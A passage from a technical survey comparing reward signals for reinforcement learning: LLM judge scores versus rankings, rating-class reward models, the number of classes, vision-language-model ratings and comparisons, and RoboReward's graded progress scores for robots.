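Ties explain most of the gap between scoring and ranking, but probably not all of it. When Flash gave a pair different scores, the order was correct about 61% of the time, compared with 66% for the pairs its rankings separated. If the untied scores had been as accurate as the rankings, scoring would have reached about 58% overall, which suggests that ties account for roughly three quarters of the 10-point gap. Yu didn't test expected scores or a 0–100 scale, either of which might have broken some of the ties.

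Ranking also failed when attempts were nearly equal. All three methods were close to chance in those cases. Both judges ranked a crash below a non-crash essentially every time. But when one lander had come to rest and another had reached the time limit, their rankings agreed with the simulator only 62% to 66% of the time.

Many of those disagreements weren't clear mistakes. In 76% of the attempts that reached the time limit, the lander was already standing still on both legs. The simulator gave no landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly, a condition the judges' instructions didn't mention. Agreement with the simulator's reward therefore understates how well the judges applied the goal they were given.

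### Training on a judge's rankings

Yu also trained landers on Flash-Lite's rankings alone. Every 20 steps, the judge ranked the attempts that were still running. An attempt's advantage was the share of the others it beat minus the share it lost to, so four attempts without ties would get 1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1. The judge's instructions also required landing on the left half of the pad, which the simulator's reward did not include.

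Before training, the judge had picked the left landing in 98% of test pairs, but by the end of every run in the first pilot, the agent crashed in every episode. Early attempts were almost all crashes, and the descriptions omitted speed and leg contact, so the judge couldn't distinguish a near-landing from a high-speed impact.

With fuller descriptions, 99% of the attempts that didn't crash ended on the left, compared with 52% for agents trained on the simulator's reward. But only 27% of attempts landed, compared with 92% for agents trained on error-free comparisons. On pairs of crashes with nearly equal rewards, the judge was still right only 53% of the time. Comparisons avoid ties, but they don't help if the judge can't distinguish the better failure from the worse one. This pilot had five runs on one task, and Yu didn't train a lander on the judge's scores, so it doesn't show that rankings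 produce better agents than scores.

Comparisons also discard the size of each difference. In one of Yu's examples, a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one earns 1 90% of the time and −20 otherwise. The risky action wins nine comparisons in ten, so training on comparisons favours it, although its average reward is −1.1. In a simple test, GRPO also favoured the risky action because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. A method without this division chose the safe action.

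In ordinary control tasks, losing this information may matter less. With error-free labels from the simulator, Yu found no significant difference between comparisons and exact rewards under GRPO in four environments. The results were precise enough to establish equivalence only on LunarLander.

### Turning rating classes into a continuous reward

White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained reward models on human ratings of short video clips. The rater places each clip in a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". The reward model gives every step in the clip a reward, and the code adds these up and rescales the total to a value $R$ between 0 and 1. The predicted probability of class $i$ is

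$$Q(i) = \frac{e^{-k(R-B_i)(R-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(R-B_j)(R-B_{j+1})}}$$

where $B_i$ and $B_{i+1}$ are the lower and upper boundaries of the class, and $k$ controls how sharply the classes separate. The code sets the boundaries so that the model puts as many clips in each class as the rater did.

Suppose there are three classes with boundaries at 1/3 and 2/3, and $k$ is 30. A clip with a total of 0.5 has a 93% chance of being "neutral". At 0.35, the chance is 58%, and nearly all the remaining probability is on "bad". Training adjusts the rewards to make the rater's actual choices more likely.

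The network can then give intermediate rewards to clips the rater never saw. If a drawer opened by 2, 6 and 10 centimetres was rated "bad", "neutral" and "good", a network that responds to the visible gap would probably score an 8-centimetre opening between "neutral" and "good". But this extra detail comes from how the network generalises, since the ratings contain no information about differences within a class. White and colleagues' formula even pulls all clips in a class toward the middle of that class's range.

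*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) also objects that this kind of training treats the classes as unrelated, so that confusing a 3 with a 4 is as bad as confusing it with a 1. That is true of ordinary classification, but here the boundaries keep the classes in order, so a larger error gets a larger penalty. In the three-class example, the training penalty for a clip rated "bad" is 3.4 if the model scores it 0.5 and 13.2 if it scores it 0.83.

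*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents a newer method that needs no boundaries. The method takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by their predicted totals, and penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its class. Clips in the same class can therefore keep different rewards.

Kharyal and colleagues also change the classes during training. They use finer classes for bad behaviour while the agent is still poor, then merge them once better attempts appear, so that the classes distinguish between the agent's current attempts. With simulated ratings, agents trained with this method learned significantly faster than those trained with any of the four alternatives in three of six environments, and reached higher final rewards in four. The gains can't be credited to the changing classes alone, because the training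 objective and the choice of clips also differed.

### How many rating classes to use

The best number of classes depends on the task as well as the rater. The table combines results from White and colleagues with results from *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped are simulated bodies that learn to move, and the other two tasks use a simulated robot arm.

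| Task | Rater | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | One of the researchers | 3 to 7 classes did better than 2 or 8 |
| Walker | A program | More classes did better |
| Quadruped | A program | Fewer classes did better |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 classes did best, 4 did worse |
| Open a drawer | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 classes did best, 4 did worse |

White and colleagues suggest that people struggle to give eight classes distinct meanings. That can't explain the Quadruped result, because a program rated those clips, applying fixed cut points without error. The researchers suspect that the even spacing of the cut points caused it. Extra classes can therefore hurt the training of a reward model even when the ratings contain no errors.

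Luu and colleagues suggest that Gemini's results differ because of the tasks, since a drawer can be partly open but a puck is either in the hole or not. Their prompt for these tasks named the classes without describing them, so adding descriptions might make four classes more useful. The evidence is also limited, with three runs per setting and ten test episodes per evaluation.

Kharyal and colleagues instead let eight people choose how many classes to use when rating 100 clips of a task. They chose between 4 and 12, and some classes contained only one clip. In simulations, Kharyal and colleagues' method performed stably as the number of classes changed, while White and colleagues' method got worse. The exact number of classes may therefore matter less with a suitable training method.

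### Why ratings caught up with comparisons

Luu and colleagues also compared ratings with the comparison method from *RL-VLM-F*, using Gemini 1.5 Pro and the same number of queries for both. Ratings did better than every other method that used vision-language models on six of seven tasks or task groups. The two methods performed similarly at opening a drawer, but comparisons nearly failed in ALFRED, a simulated kitchen where the agent follows written instructions.

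The two studies differed in much besides the use of ratings. The 2024 experiment used raw scores from 0 to 1, while Luu and colleagues used a few named classes and corrected for two problems in the ratings. The first problem was that "bad" ratings were so common early in training that some batches contained nothing else, so the reward model tended to predict "bad" for everything. Luu and colleagues therefore drew examples from every class for each batch and gave rare classes more weight. The second problem was that some ratings were mistaken. To limit the damage from these, they replaced the usual penalty with one that can't exceed 2 for any single rating, and this change helped the most.

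The kitchen comparison may also have favoured ratings because, in the published prompt, the model is instructed to rate every step in a segment, so one query could return several ratings but only one comparison. The prompt describes an "average" step as partial completion or a step critical to the goal, such as bringing the target object into view. On picking up and placing objects, agents trained with these ratings outperformed agents that the environment rewarded only for success.

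*VLM-AR3L* (2026) combines absolute and relative rewards. It reports that absolute rewards work well when overall progress is clearly defined, while relative rewards are more robust when the task is ambiguous, repeats in cycles or takes many steps. Katkuri (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, trained reward models on rankings of several images and found the rankings as effective as pairwise comparisons on simulated robot tasks.

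### A progress score as the reward

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of pass/fail and graded rewards for robots. They trained vision-language models to predict one of three types of reward from a whole episode: success or failure, progress in five grades, or progress as any number from 0 to 1. They then used the predictions directly as rewards on three simulated tasks, with three runs each.

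Both progress rewards trained agents much faster than the predicted pass/fail reward, and five grades did about as well as continuous scores. But agents trained on the simulator's true pass/fail verdicts did slightly better than those trained on either progress reward, so two values were enough when the verdicts were correct, and the problem was the model's errors in predicting them. Predicted pass/fail rewards may have done worse than progress rewards because misjudging a borderline episode changes a five-grade score by one grade but reverses a pass/fail verdict.

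For real robots, Lee and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give scores from 1 to 5, with a description for each score. A 4, for instance, means the result "misses a single minor requirement". The table shows how often the robot succeeded in 20 trials after training with different rewards.

| Reward | Move a toy onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
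| Human pass/fail | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B, 1–5 | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, 1–5 | 10% | 45% |

The two models used the same scale, but the robots trained on their scores performed very differently. On a separate test set, RoboReward's scores were off by 0.67 points on average and Gemini's by 0.91. Human verdicts, which had only two values, gave the best results on both tasks. With 20 trials each, the human lead over RoboReward could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that having five grades made up for the model's errors.

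Anyone who reuses these scores also has to check their scale. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) rescales RoboReward's output to between 0 and 1 to match the pass/fail rewards in its demonstration data. Without rescaling, a complete failure would score 1, the same as a success in the demonstrations.
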